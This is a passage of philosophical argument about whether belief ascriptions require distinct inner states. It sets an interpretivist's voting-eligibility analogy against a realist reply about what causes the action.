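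An interpretivist can object to the settlement too, on the grounds that our ascriptions would still be true if no one ever found states that register single beliefs. Stainton (1997), in *The Deflation of Belief States*, places the philosopher Arthur Collins in a tradition that compares believing something to winning a game or being eligible to vote. Nobody would look for a voter's eligibility inside her body. Suppose neuroscientists found that everything a person knows is spread across her whole brain, so that no part or state corresponds to her expecting rain. We would still say that she took her umbrella because she expected rain, and it is hard to believe that we would be wrong. If we would be right, the word "belief" does not require a state that registers each belief.

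A realist can reply that the neuroscientists in this story have ruled out only separate inner states. The woman's brain, as a whole, still takes in the sight of the clouds and moves her arm because of it. If they had found a tape of prepared movements instead, many of us would hesitate to say that she had expected anything. The comparison with voting is also weak in one important way, because being eligible doesn't send anyone to the polling station, whereas expecting rain does seem to be part of what sent the woman to the hall stand.
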